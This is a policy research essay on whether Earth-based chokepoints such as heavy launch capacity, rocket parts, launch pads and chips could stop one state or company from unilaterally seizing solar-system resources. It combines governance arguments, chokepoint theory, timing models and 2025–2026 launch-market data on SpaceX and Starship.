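# Earth-surface chokepoints for preventing a unilateral seizure of space resources

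## Why controls on Earth could decide who gets space resources

Space resources are the energy and raw materials beyond Earth: sunlight, and the metals, water and rock of the Moon, the asteroids and the other planets. Hardly anyone uses them yet, apart from the sunlight that powers satellites. Brookings' *Artemis II and the rapid rise of a global space economy* (2026) puts the whole space economy at $613 billion in 2025, well under 1% of world output. But progress in AI and robotics has led some researchers to take seriously the possibility of a much larger space economy, in which machines mine asteroids, build solar collectors from the metal and use the power to build more machines. Whoever did this first might take most of the resources in space.

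A *unilateral seizure* of space resources means one state, company or bloc taking a controlling share of them without the consent of the others. Such a project would depend on Earth for rockets, launch sites, propellant, electronics and computing until industry in space could maintain and copy itself. Some of these inputs are *chokepoints*, meaning that the project cannot do without them and a handful of suppliers can withhold them. If other countries hold the right chokepoints, they may be able to stop or delay a seizure without fighting in space, but chokepoints held by the would-be seizer are no help and may make things worse.

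### What there is to take

Almost all the energy in the solar system comes out of the Sun, and almost all of that misses Earth. The fraction that hits is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit: πR² / 4πd², with R about 6,400 km and d about 150 million km. That comes to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or roughly half a billionth. (Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), put it at "two-billionths", evidently a slip for one two-billionth. Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

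MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humanity's energy use equals about 0.01% of the sunlight reaching Earth. Energy use could therefore grow about ten-thousandfold on Earth before matching that sunlight, and a further two-billionfold beyond it. But energy used on Earth ends up as heat, and they calculate that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight that falls on Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees. A very large industry would therefore have reasons to leave even if it still had room to grow on Earth.

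The usual proposal for collecting the Sun's output is a *Dyson swarm*, a large number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun, so nobody needs to build a solid shell. Even one thousandth of a full swarm would gather about two million times the sunlight that Earth receives.

### Taking without claiming

A first mover could seize space resources without formally claiming them. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse's Forethought paper, it could put solar farms in space and so establish "a physical presence that's difficult to challenge", even while the legality was still disputed. The paper compares this to the expansion of Russia, whose territory grew about fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and which still owes much of its power to that land. The parallel is loose because Russia conquered people who fought back, whereas the asteroids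 have no inhabitants. A country could therefore come to dominate all the others without military action and without making any of them poorer in absolute terms. The other countries would have only a weak motive to intervene while intervention could still work, because they would not yet have lost anything.

Strategists have begun to describe how a country could take control of space resources. The stages in a scheme from Dauntless Space are exploration (finding the key places), expansion (extending national infrastructure to control them), exploitation (profiting from them) and, if someone contests the area, exclusion. The country takes possession well before any attempt to keep others out. *National Security Motivations for Lunar Industrial Development*, a National Academies presentation, described American grand strategy as competition "for economic dominance in the solar system". That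 is one presenter's interpretation and not a government commitment, but the idea is no longer confined to people who write about the far future.

The relevant law is the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which had 118 parties in late 2025, including every major spacefaring nation, according to Orbital Radar's *Space Policy & Regulation*. Article I says that the exploration and use of space must benefit all countries and "shall be the province of all mankind". It allows all states to explore and use space on an equal footing, with free access to all areas of celestial bodies. Article II prohibits national appropriation of space or celestial bodies by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means.

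The Outer Space Treaty lets countries use space freely, but use cannot give them ownership. It is unclear whether a company that digs up lunar ice and sells it is using the Moon or appropriating part of it. Since 2015, American law has let US citizens own and sell what they extract, while disclaiming sovereignty over the place it came from. The Artemis Accords, a US-led set of non-binding principles, take the same position. Under this interpretation, a miner is like a fishing crew that owns its catch but not the sea. An article in The Space Review defends using such national laws to fill in the treaty's "often-unclear legal principles" because, it argues, America's rivals would never agree to a good shared framework. China and Russia have declined to sign the Accords and are building their own lunar framework.

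Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) argues that the United States has spent decades deregulating a domain that international law meant to serve collective and future interests, and that SpaceX's dominance is the result. Critics rely on the phrase "the province of all mankind", but the treaty applies it to the exploration and use of space, not to space itself, so it does not settle who owns extracted ore. The comparison with trawlers, which own their catch but not the sea, also becomes weaker as the amount extracted grows. Taking a few tonnes of lunar soil leaves the Moon there for everyone else, but dismantling an asteroid leaves nothing for others to use. A solar collector orbiting the Sun extracts nothing from any celestial body, but it does occupy an orbit and catch light. No court has had to decide whether a billion of them would amount to appropriation by "use or occupation".

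Clearer rules would still be worth having, though they could stop a seizure only if someone had the means to enforce them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if exclusive grabs plainly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. *Space governance*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes a suggestion that governments allocate property in space in advance. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill gives the grabbing of unowned resources as a reason to work on space governance.

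### How a lead on Earth could become permanent

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, set out the economic version of the worry in August 2025, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). His question is whether the country that leads in AI could end up with nearly all of world output without attacking anybody. He considers two routes. One is plain growth. Once AI and robots can do all the work, output buys more labour, which makes more output, so growth speeds up and a trading bloc that starts with over half of world output pulls away from the rest. Davidson thinks copying is the weak point of that story, because followers can adopt technologies that the leader had to invent. The other route is what he calls the Grabbing New Resources argument:

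1. Only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth.
2. Technology will at some point make the rest of it usable, which could multiply output by around a billion if raw materials do not run short.
3. A country with a temporary lead, whether technological, economic or military, could use it to take the solar system's resources before the others arrive.
4. It would then control more than 99.9% of all resources, and could plausibly go on to secure whatever lies beyond the solar system.

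Davidson draws two separate conclusions from this. Here *s* is the leader's share of world output at the time of the grab, and *S* is the share of space resources it gets. Space holds about two billion times the energy that Earth receives, so the leader's long-run share of everything is very nearly *S*, whatever happens on Earth afterwards.

The safer conclusion is that a temporary lead could become permanent even if the leader takes only a share of space resources equal to its share of world output (*S* = *s*). Suppose the United States reaches 90% of world output thanks to a technological lead. Technology has limits, and as the leader nears them, its growth slows, other countries catch up, and its share of output falls. But if it has taken 90% of the solar system by then, it will permanently have nine times as much sunlight and metal as all the others combined, even after they match its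 technology.

The bolder conclusion is that a country could enlarge its lead by seizing space resources, turning a 60% share into 99%. This requires *S* to be much bigger than *s*, which means the race must be winner-takes-all. Davidson is evenly split on whether it is. A country with 60% of world output might get just 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries foresee their subordination and act to prevent it, though the leader might dissuade them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty. In a 60–40 split, the other countries would together still have nearly 900 million times all the sunlight Earth receives, so they would be poor only relative to the leader.

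Whether withholding rockets or chips would help depends on which conclusion is right. If the leader's advantage would fade by itself, delay is valuable because each year the seizure is put off increases the followers' share. But in a winner-takes-all race, holding back the front runner may only let whoever is second take everything.

A company might do it too. Davidson imagines a firm with a monopoly on frontier AI, $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before its rivals catch up. To overtake the rest of the world, which has roughly $400 trillion of productive capital, the firm would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson first rated this unlikely because he estimated that doubling would take about a year in the period just after human-level AI. He later added that it looks more plausible if the firm starts with the stronger AI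 that a burst of automated software research would produce.

### Whether the first mover takes everything

Forethought's podcast *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (November 2026) discusses some reasons to expect a winner-takes-all race. The first mover would gain scarce orbital slots, more rounds of trial and error, a lead in space robotics, and mass that it never has to launch from Earth. The last advantage matters most here because it would also let a leader escape controls on the ground. Parrack and Davidson also discuss whether the United States could "pull up the ladder" and lock rivals out of space entirely. Parrack expects it to build the capability but refrain from using it.

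Blocking rivals' access to space with debris is harder than it sounds. In Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, Moorhouse considers a first mover that leaves Earth, then fills the orbits behind it with sand or ball bearings so that nobody can follow for years. He concludes that this could ruin the most useful orbits for satellites but, except under very pessimistic assumptions, would not stop rockets from passing through. The saboteur would have to work covertly and fast, and rockets could carry shielding, which they mostly lack today because collisions are so rare. Moorhouse does not rule out better methods of denying launch. Armed forces have presumably considered them already, since shooting down a missile as it climbs is a similar problem.

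Investors have made bolder claims. Delian Asparouhov, founder of the space manufacturing start-up Varda, said that whoever masters economic activity in low Earth orbit "basically wins the rest of the solar system", according to Semafor. He has a company to promote, and the remark doesn't explain how this would happen. There is also a physical reason to doubt him, since solar collectors nearer the Sun shade those further out. A late arrival with a more heat-resistant design could build inside the first mover's swarm, unless the first mover was prepared to use force. The claim that space could make a lead permanent is therefore better supported than the claim that it could enlarge one, and a permanent lead would be harmful even if it never grew.

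### Whether Earth settles it first

People who work on space governance sometimes picture three successive contests. Advanced AI and self-copying machines would decide the first, which is for Earth. The second is for the solar system and goes to whoever controls a Dyson swarm. The third is for the galaxy. Each later contest matters only if the one before it ends without a winner. The contest for the galaxy probably matters least, since whoever commands the Sun's power can send the fastest probes and interfere with everyone else's.

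The obvious objection is that the contest for Earth may already settle who gets space resources. The economy on Earth can still double so many times that one country could build an unbeatable lead without going to space. Machines that can build an industry from asteroid rock can also do it with rock on Earth. Every power that had them would start building on Earth at once, rather than stand idle for the year or so that a rival in space would need to get decisively ahead. However, heat and land limit growth on Earth, and a country that was losing there could put everything into space instead. The Forethought podcast discusses whether an American lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth.

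Engineers also object that most of the machinery does not exist. Getting from today's studies of lunar mining to a factory that runs and copies itself in deep space would take an effort larger than Apollo. This favours the use of chokepoints, because it suggests that others would see such a large project coming and that it would need supplies for a long time.

How open the contest will be by then depends partly on whether early leads in AI last. At RAND, an American policy research organisation, Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled a leading and a following bloc, with head starts of 3 to 24 months. The gap in the quality of their technology, *x*, changes at the rate

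φ + λ*x* + β*z*

where φ is the push from the head start, *z* is the gap in how widely the two blocs have put AI to work, and β is how much that use teaches the developers. The interesting term is λ. If it is negative, copying wears the lead down; if it is positive, better AI speeds up its own improvement and the lead feeds itself. Gaps in hardware and capital enter through similar equations.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times. Depending on the scenario, 20 to 24% of runs were of the kind that returns to parity, and 39 to 62% reached a hundredfold gap in income per head within 20 years. In the remaining runs the gap grew slowly, and the leader's income averaged only 1.3 times the follower's at the end. These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew λ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which meant that about five runs in eight assumed self-improving AI from the start. Those runs produced 96%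 of the hundredfold gaps.

The model doesn't include space resources, but its outcomes bear on Davidson's argument. If the gap between the blocs reaches a hundredfold, the contest has already been decided on Earth, and seizing space resources would only make the result permanent. If the blocs return to parity, the leader has a period beforehand in which it could use space resources to make its temporary advantage permanent. If the leader has 1.3 times the income of an equally populous rival, it has 57% of the total. This is close to the 60% country in Davidson's argument, whose prospects depend on whether the race is winner-takes-all.

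Sytsma also tested what happens when the follower resists late, after the leader's income has reached five times the follower's. A strong denial package represented tight controls on advanced chips, along with limits on supply chains and new infrastructure. In runs with self-improving AI, it prevented the hundredfold gap only 12% of the time and typically delayed it by about a year in the rest. Leads that came from reinvested profits rather than self-improvement were easier to stop. If anything similar holds for space, withholding has to begin early, while the threat still looks speculative.

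### The argument in six premises

The case for using controls on Earth to prevent a unilateral seizure needs all of these to be true:

1. Seizure is possible: one state, company or bloc could take a controlling share of space resources before the others could stop it or join in.
2. For a time, the project would depend on things that people make or do on Earth. How long depends largely on how much of its own equipment an industry in space can make from local materials.
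3. Some of those inputs are ones that a supplier can actually withhold.
4. Parties willing to prevent a seizure are able to withhold them.
5. The window is long enough, so that losing the input hurts the project before it learns to make the input itself or to do without.
6. Those parties can agree on when and how to withhold, and their agreement does not itself produce a seizure, by them or by the next in line.

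The consequences depend on which premise fails. If the window is too short, the controls still cause some delay. But if the party attempting the seizure controls the launch sites or the chips, it can use that control to keep everyone else from reaching space.

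## What counts as a chokepoint

The traditional examples of chokepoints, according to the Wilson Center's *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power*, are narrow sea passages that a great deal of trade has to use, such as Malacca, Suez and Hormuz. For space resources, the term needs a narrower definition. A chokepoint here is an input that a project cannot do without and that a few *holders*, whether states or companies, can withhold.

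Withholding means declining to sell, ship, license or load. Many obstacles to a project are not chokepoints, such as a bottleneck, which slows everyone but which nobody controls. For example, the planets line up for an efficient flight to Mars only about once every 26 months, which delays every Mars project but gives no government leverage over another.

A blockade uses force against goods in transit. When Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, it hit a few ships with cheap drones and missiles. Tankers carrying other Gulf states' oil then stayed away, while Iran's own oil sailed through (Fishman 2026, *How to Fight an Economic War*). Fishman counts the strait as a chokepoint, but under the tighter definition this was a blockade, because Iran did not control the sale of its neighbours' oil and had to use force to stop it. Shooting down a rival's rockets would also be a blockade, and much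 closer to war than refusing to sell the rival rocket engines.

A legal ban is not a chokepoint, because it doesn't deprive a project of anything it needs. A country that broke the Outer Space Treaty's rule against appropriation would still have its rockets. A launch licence is an in-between case, since a government that refuses one can also send police to the pad. Monitoring doesn't stop a project either, though those who can monitor it can often also cut off something it needs.

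### Watching and cutting off

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) call this kind of power *weaponized interdependence*. They argue that newcomers to an economic network tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, which leaves everybody dependent on a few hubs. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. A group of American and European banks set it up in the 1970s to replace the telegram and telex, and by 2016 it linked some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Nobody designed SWIFT as a weapon, but governments with authority over a hub like this can learn from what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out of it (the "chokepoint effect").

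A government can have one of these powers without the other. The United States could collect data from the internet companies on its soil, but it had no institutions for ordering those companies to cut other countries off. SWIFT is headquartered near Brussels, but the European Union could use it against anyone only when all member states agreed on formal sanctions. A holder therefore needs both jurisdiction over the hub and a domestic authority with the legal power to order a cutoff. A country that hosts the world's only maker of some rocket part, but has no export-control law, has little power to deny that part to others.

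Farrell and Newman write mostly about states. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence in terms of any "actor" that exploits its position in a network. This definition suits space better because a launch company can turn a customer away without asking its government.

### Four properties from AI

The most detailed account of what makes an input controllable comes from AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why a government that wants to steer AI might do it through *compute*, the advanced chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. They name four properties:

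- Compute is detectable. In early 2024 a large AI supercomputer had tens of thousands of chips and drew up to dozens of megawatts. Someone might hide one underground, but most data centres show up in satellite images.
- It is excludable. Whoever has the chips can unplug them, and two users cannot use the same computing power at the same time. Algorithms are much harder to keep from people, as the US government learned in the 1970s when it failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.
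- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations a second each one performs. Nobody can measure a country's research talent that way.
- It comes from a concentrated supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a newcomer cannot quickly add supply.

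Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, and rate data, algorithms and talent high on none. Detectability helps others notice a project sooner, and excludability makes it possible to withhold an input. Quantifiability lets the parties to an agreement set a limit and check that it is being followed. Concentration reduces the number of parties who have to agree. For comparison, each of the dual-use goods that the nuclear-exporting countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

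Fishman thinks a country or close alliance needs a near-monopoly on supply to have a chokepoint. His examples are shares of around 90%: the dollar's in foreign exchange transactions, Nvidia's in AI chips (over 85%), and China's in rare-earth refining. By contrast, the United States buys about 13% of the world's imports, so a country shut out of the American market could still sell to nearly all the rest. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger find that coercive power grows disproportionately as the holder approaches control of the entire supply. A target can therefore recover much of its security by diversifying a little, and the last supplier to join a coalition can matter more than all the earlier ones.

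A dominant share gives no leverage if the target can quickly replace the goods. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and it ran short when China curbed exports. Within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Rare earths are harder to replace. Fishman estimates that a typical mining project takes nine years, while the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has projected that America could break China's hold in two years. Because these estimates differ so much, the holder of a chokepoint will often have to act without knowing how long its leverage will last.

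### Three tests that space adds

An input can have all four properties and still fail to stop a seizure. Whether it works depends first on how little of the input a seizure requires. For nuclear explosives, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make one, allowing for losses along the way. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 10 tonnes for natural uranium, so losing track of a few kilograms is far more serious with plutonium.

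In space, the corresponding quantity is what it takes to launch and equip a *seed*, the first set of machines from which an industry would grow. If suppliers make a million suitable chips a year and the seed needs a thousand, diverting 0.1% of a year's output is enough to defeat a control on chips. If the seed needs half the world's heavy rockets, a control on rockets can still work despite a good deal of cheating.

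Starting with a small seed is also less of a handicap than it looks. If the industry doubles every year, a seed one-eighth the size is only three doublings, or three years, behind. Part of the case for compute governance therefore applies poorly here. Sastry and colleagues accept that any given AI capability gets cheaper every year, but they expect the most capable models to keep needing the most compute, so governments can still control the frontier. A seed only has to be good enough to copy itself. Once a cheap seed can do that, withholding the means to build a bigger one delays growth by only a few doublings.

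The second test is how easily the project can stockpile the input. A planner can buy chips years ahead and store them. Liquid oxygen slowly boils away, so a large reserve is inconvenient to maintain. Reusable rockets also act as a stockpile, because the existing fleet can keep flying after a supplier stops delivering new ones.

Finally, whether a chokepoint helps prevent a seizure depends on who holds it. American controls on chip exports work, to the extent that they do, because the United States and its allies hold the supply and the country they want to slow down does not. If the party attempting the seizure makes the input itself, all four properties work in its favour.

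A holder that opposes the seizure must also be willing to bear the cost of using its chokepoint. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Fishman cites an estimate that losing 30% of its supply of neodymium, one of the rare earths, would cost the United States 2.2% of GDP, or more than $600 billion. Few holders could inflict so much damage for so little lost revenue. Preventing a seizure may justify a worse trade-off, but a rocket-parts maker whose biggest customer is the suspect will be slow to accept that, and its government may be too.

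### The timing condition

A cut-off also has to come in time. Counting from the day the project starts, the condition is

*notice* + *agree* + *bite* < *substitute*, and also < *self-sustaining*

Here *notice* is the time until others realise what the project is, and *agree* is the further time the holders need to decide on a cut-off and order it. *Bite* is the time from the order until the project runs short, which depends mostly on its stockpile. *Substitute* is the time the project needs to make the input itself or do without it, and *self-sustaining* is the time until the industry in space needs no supplies from Earth.

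The substitution clock starts on day one, before anyone has withheld anything, because countries prepare early. Western governments put sanctions on Russia in 2014, and China, which was not the target, launched its own payment system the next year. A government that planned to take the solar system would presumably start on its substitutes at once. If it waited for the cut-off, the holders' task would be easier, because only *bite* would have to be shorter than the substitution time, though the full sum would still have to come before the self-sustaining date.

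The IAEA makes a similar worst-case assumption. It estimates how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb if it had already built the plants, tested the processes and assembled everything else. The estimates are 7–10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These times determine how quickly inspectors need to detect a theft. They don't include time for governments to argue about what to do next, which in the space case could easily take longer than detection.

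Suppose a country called Norland is sending up a seed, and its rocket engines need a valve made by only one foreign firm. Norland uses 40 valves a month and keeps 480 in store. Other governments take 6 months to realise what Norland is doing and 9 more to stop the exports. The store then lasts 480 ÷ 40 = 12 months, so Norland runs out in month 27. Its own valve plant opens in month 36, and its space industry would need no supplies after month 60. The valves run out before either date, so the condition holds, and the rockets stand idle for nine months.

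| Case | Notice | Agree | Bite | Valves run short in month | Own plant opens in month | Self-sustaining in month | Months of shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6 | 9 | 12 | 27 | 36 | 60 | 9 |
| Store of 960 valves | 6 | 9 | 24 | 39 | 36 | 60 | 0 |
| Store of 960, cut-off agreed in advance | 6 | 1 | 24 | 31 | 36 | 60 | 5 |
| Another supplier sells 10 a month | 6 | 9 | 16 | 31 | 36 | 60 | 5, at a quarter of normal speed |
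| Faster growth in space | 6 | 9 | 12 | 27 | 36 | 24 | 0 |

Even in the good case, the holders gain only nine months. Norland can cancel that gain by doubling its store of valves, which would cost $24 million at $50,000 a valve, little for a project like this. The holders recover five months if they have agreed beforehand on what would trigger a cut-off. A small second supplier makes the store last longer and keeps a quarter of the launches going after it runs out. In the last row, nothing about the valves has changed, but the industry in space no longer needs them by three months before the shortage would have started.

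### Some hard cases

Rocket propellant is cheap and many countries can make it, so nobody can corner the supply. Farrell and Newman make the same point about oil, whose market is too diversified to have a single point of control. But a large rocket must load its propellant at a pad with the right tanks, pumps and pipes, and few places have those, so the pad is the chokepoint, if there is one. A government that wanted to stop a launch would do better to close the pad than to ration methane.

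A monopoly is harder to deal with when it belongs to the suspect. Suppose the company that flies nearly all the world's heavy rockets is also the one that wants the asteroids. Its rockets pass all four of Sastry and colleagues' tests, but the suspect controls them. Someone else may still be able to stop the company. Its home government has jurisdiction over it and could act, unless that government is a partner in the project. The company may also depend on a part from abroad, much as the chip designers depend on TSMC and TSMC depends on ASML. Mertens, a researcher at Princeton University, notes that one of a firm's products can be a potent chokepoint when its other products are not. So the search has to go part by part rather than rely on a list of powerful companies.

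Everything that leaves Earth has to pass through low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km, but this region is too large to block easily. The Strait of Gibraltar is about 14 km wide at its narrowest, whereas a sphere around the Earth at an altitude of 400 km has an area of some 576 million square kilometres. In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), Moorhouse finds no "Gibraltar-style" chokepoint for access to space. A rocket crosses the most crowded band in only about eight minutes. Debris also spreads out across orbits, so anyone who used it to block one country's launches would endanger everyone's, including their own. There appears to be no narrow passage further out either. Many missions beyond Earth pass L1, a point where gravitational pulls balance, but spacecraft can take several families of routes that avoid it.

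No one can withhold low Earth orbit, and trying to close it would amount to a blockade. The ground offers better chokepoints. Launch sites are very hard to hide, as Forethought points out, and launch companies such as SpaceX already inspect what they carry, mainly to keep a faulty payload from wrecking the flight. An inspector at the pad can examine a payload while someone can still refuse to launch it.

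## Heavy launch capacity

Stopping a payload at the pad achieves little if its owner can launch it on another rocket. A seed would probably need *heavy launch*, meaning rockets that can put tens of tonnes or more into low Earth orbit in one flight, and few of these are available. SpaceX's Falcon rockets carried about four-fifths of everything that reached orbit in 2025. SpaceX's share will rise further if its next rocket, Starship, works as planned.

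### Tonnes and launches

Measured by number of launches, the industry looks fairly competitive. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* lists 325 orbital launches in 2025, including 165 by SpaceX and 68 by CASC, China's main state-owned rocket builder. By country, the United States had 193 and China 93. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell, whose catalogue many other counts rely on, lists 329 attempts in *Satellite statistics* on his site, Jonathan's Space Pages, 181 of them American. Most of the difference between the two American totals comes from Rocket Lab, which is headquartered in the United States but launches mainly from New Zealand. By late September 2026, McDowell had counted 121 American attempts out of 226, about the same share as in 2025.

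SpaceX's share of world launch is larger by mass than by number of launches. By BryceTech's figures, its average launch in 2025 carried 13.5 tonnes, while everyone else's carried 3.0. The data company Kadoa used McDowell's catalogue to calculate SpaceX's share of mass in *SpaceX Launches More Mass to Orbit Than the Rest of the World* (2026) and got almost the same result. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2026) gives figures for January to March 2026, and the next edition covers April to June.

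| Measure | SpaceX | Everyone else | SpaceX's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches, 2025 (BryceTech) | 165 | 160 | 51% |
| Payload, 2025 (BryceTech) | 2,225 t | 487 t | 82% |
| Payload, 2025 (Kadoa) | 2,330 t | 537 t | 81% |
| Payload, January–March 2026 (BryceTech) | 556 t | 91 t | 86% |
| Payload, April–June 2026 (BryceTech) | 491 t | 241 t | 67% |
| Payload, January to 14 November 2026 (Kadoa) | 1,683 t | about 510 t | about 77% |

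SpaceX's share of launched mass slipped a little in 2026. By mid-November, the other launchers had nearly matched their 2025 total, while SpaceX was on track to carry less than in 2025. This shift may mean little. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches Q2 2026* (2026) points out that quarterly totals now follow the schedules of a handful of large satellite constellations. The 2026 figures are also provisional, because about a third of the year's Falcon launches have only early mass estimates.

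Mass is a better measure than launch count for judging a seizure, because a project has to lift a certain tonnage of machinery. Rocket Lab's small Electron rocket lifts roughly 300 kg, so 500 Electron flights would match one Starship carrying 150 tonnes. In a table of launches, each of those flights counts as much as the Starship. Tonnage is also biased, since a tonne is harder to send to a high orbit than to a low one. Kadoa notes that 79% of Europe's payload has gone towards geostationary orbit, where a rocket can lift only about half as much. Even if each of those tonnes counts double, Europe's total since 1965 is about 2,800 tonnes, not much more than SpaceX carried in 2025 alone.

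According to Via Satellite's *BryceTech Report Shows SpaceX Accounted for 50% of Launches in 2025* (2026), 122 of SpaceX's 165 launches in 2025 carried satellites for Starlink, its own internet service. Excluding Starlink, the world launched 909 tonnes, of which SpaceX carried about 370, or 41%. Leaving Starlink out makes SpaceX's hold on the commercial market look weaker, but launching mostly its own satellites strengthens its position in a race for space resources. SpaceX could postpone some Starlink launches and use the rockets to launch a seed, whereas a company that depended on customers' satellites would have to break contracts to do so.

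The OECD's *Shifting market dynamics in the space economy* (2026) counts only 12 countries that have shown they can launch to orbit. It also describes much of the demand for launches as captive, because governments usually want their satellites on their own country's rockets. This demand sustains several small alternatives to SpaceX that could not compete with it on price.

### What full reuse changes

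Starship has two stages. The lower stage, a booster called Super Heavy, powers the first part of the climb and then flies back to the launch tower, where two mechanical arms catch it. The upper stage, called the ship, carries the cargo to orbit and is meant to return to the same arms. SpaceX recovers the Falcon 9's booster but discards its upper stage on every flight.

Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates what recovering both stages would do to costs. It divides the price of building each stage by the number of flights that stage makes, adds the cost of operating and refurbishing the rocket, and divides the result by the payload:

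cost per kg = (*B*/*m* + *S*/*n* + *O*) / payload

Here *B* is the cost of the booster ($60 million), *S* is the cost of the ship ($30 million), *m* and *n* are the number of flights each makes, and *O* is the operating cost per flight, which starts at $5 million and falls with practice. A ship that returns carries less cargo because it needs fuel to land. The last two columns below apply these figures to launching 150,000 tonnes a year, about 52 times what the world launched in 2025.

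| Flights per booster / ship | Cost per flight | Payload | Cost per kg | Yearly cost of 150,000 t | Ships to build each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | $95m | 200 t | $475 | $71bn | 750 |
| 10 / 1 | $41m | 180 t | $228 | $34bn | 833 |
| 10 / 10 | $14m | 150 t | $93 | $14bn | 100 |
| 25 / 25 | $7.6m | 150 t | $51 | $7.6bn | 40 |
| 100 / 100 | $2.9m | 150 t | $19 | $2.9bn | 10 |

Forethought's May 2026 report puts the current launch cost at about $1,500 per kg. At that rate, launching the same 150,000 tonnes would cost $225 billion a year. However often the rocket flies, propellant and ground operations keep the cost from falling below about $13 per kg.

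Most of the saving comes in a ship's first ten flights. Reuse also reduces the number of ships a company must build. To move this much mass, its factory would have to build two ships a day if each flew once, but fewer than one a week if each flew 25 times. Reuse therefore probably shifts the limit on capacity from factory output to crews' turnaround time or the number of launch pads.

These are estimates for a rocket that has not yet entered regular service. Falcon boosters typically fly around 15 times, and the most flights by one booster is 33, but they don't have to survive a return from orbit. The payload is uncertain too. Starburst's *Launch after launch* gives the reusable Starship's design figure as 100 tonnes rather than 150, which alone would raise the estimate of $93 per kg to $140.

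SpaceX might not pass the savings on to its customers. Starburst reports that a Starship launch for the planned Starlab space station was booked for $90 million, or $600 per kg even with 150 tonnes on board. Until a competitor can undercut it, SpaceX can launch its own cargo at cost and charge everyone else several times more. A rival project that depended on SpaceX would fall behind even if SpaceX never refused to launch its cargo.

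### Where Starship stands

By the start of 2026, Starship had flown 11 times. The tower could catch boosters, and SpaceX had reflown two of them, but no ship had done better than a controlled splashdown in the ocean. The heat shield was the main obstacle to reusing the ship. The ship's underside gets hotter than 1,400°C on the way down, and a shield that needs expensive repairs after each flight would defeat the purpose.

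On 14 November 2026, SpaceX's launch tower caught a Starship upper stage for the first time, after a flight of 22.5 hours and 14 orbits (Boyle, 2026, *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time*). The booster from the same flight set off a low-fuel alarm on its way back and came down in the Gulf of Mexico instead. SpaceX has caught three boosters on earlier flights, but it has yet to show that it can fly either stage again quickly (Wall, 2026, *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*).

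SpaceX has not yet flown any ship twice. The catch proved that a ship can return intact, but Greenwood (2026) notes in *What Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* that engineers still have to determine the condition of the heat shield and engines. Until a ship flies again, the "10 / 10" line in the table is a projection, and SpaceX is somewhere between the first two lines.

SpaceX also has yet to master refuelling in orbit. A Starship reaches low Earth orbit with little propellant left, so other Starships must refuel it before it can carry a full load any further, such as to the asteroids. If each cargo ship needed ten tankers, for example, 1,000 flights a year would send about 90 loaded ships beyond low orbit, carrying some 14,000 tonnes rather than 150,000.

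The remaining gap is cadence, the number of flights a year. Starship made four flights between the start of 2026 and mid-November. A presidential memorandum of August 2026, described by David (2026) in *Space Launch*, sets a goal of enabling over 1,000 launches and reentries a year from the United States by 2030. Since each flight of a reusable ship includes one launch and one reentry, about 500 Starship flights a year might meet that goal. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has spoken of 10,000 launches a year by the same date, or more than one an hour.

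Musk's forecasts tend to run early. According to Asianet Newsable, he predicted in 2025 that Starship would be flying often in 2026, that SpaceX would then carry over 95% of the world's payload, and that its share might reach 98% in 2027. SpaceX's share for 2026 has been about 77%, all of it on Falcons. The consultancy Analysys Mason says in *SpaceX's Starship* that satellite companies overestimate the rocket's effect on the launch market. Forethought allows for such delays in its slower scenario, in which Starship becomes rapidly reusable only in mid-2030. Eighteen ships then each fly once every six days throughout 2031, for a total of 1,095 launches that year.

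### The rivals

China is the only other country that has recovered a booster from an orbital launch. CASC's commercial arm did it in 2026, catching a Long March 10B booster in a net at sea. China's counterpart to Starship is the Long March 9, which has a planned payload of 150 tonnes. Forethought expects it to fly no earlier than 2030 and possibly as late as 2033. Several private Chinese companies are also building rockets, mostly for small satellites.

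The Aerospace Corporation (2026), an American research organisation, names two companies investing heavily in very large rockets, SpaceX and Blue Origin. Blue Origin's New Glenn lifts 45 tonnes and first landed its booster in November 2025. A larger version that could carry more than 70 tonnes may appear in 2027. Blue Origin studied reusing the upper stage for four years and then shelved the idea, so Forethought sees no way for New Glenn to get near Starship's costs. Because New Glenn is also American, competition from it would weaken SpaceX's position but not that of the United States.

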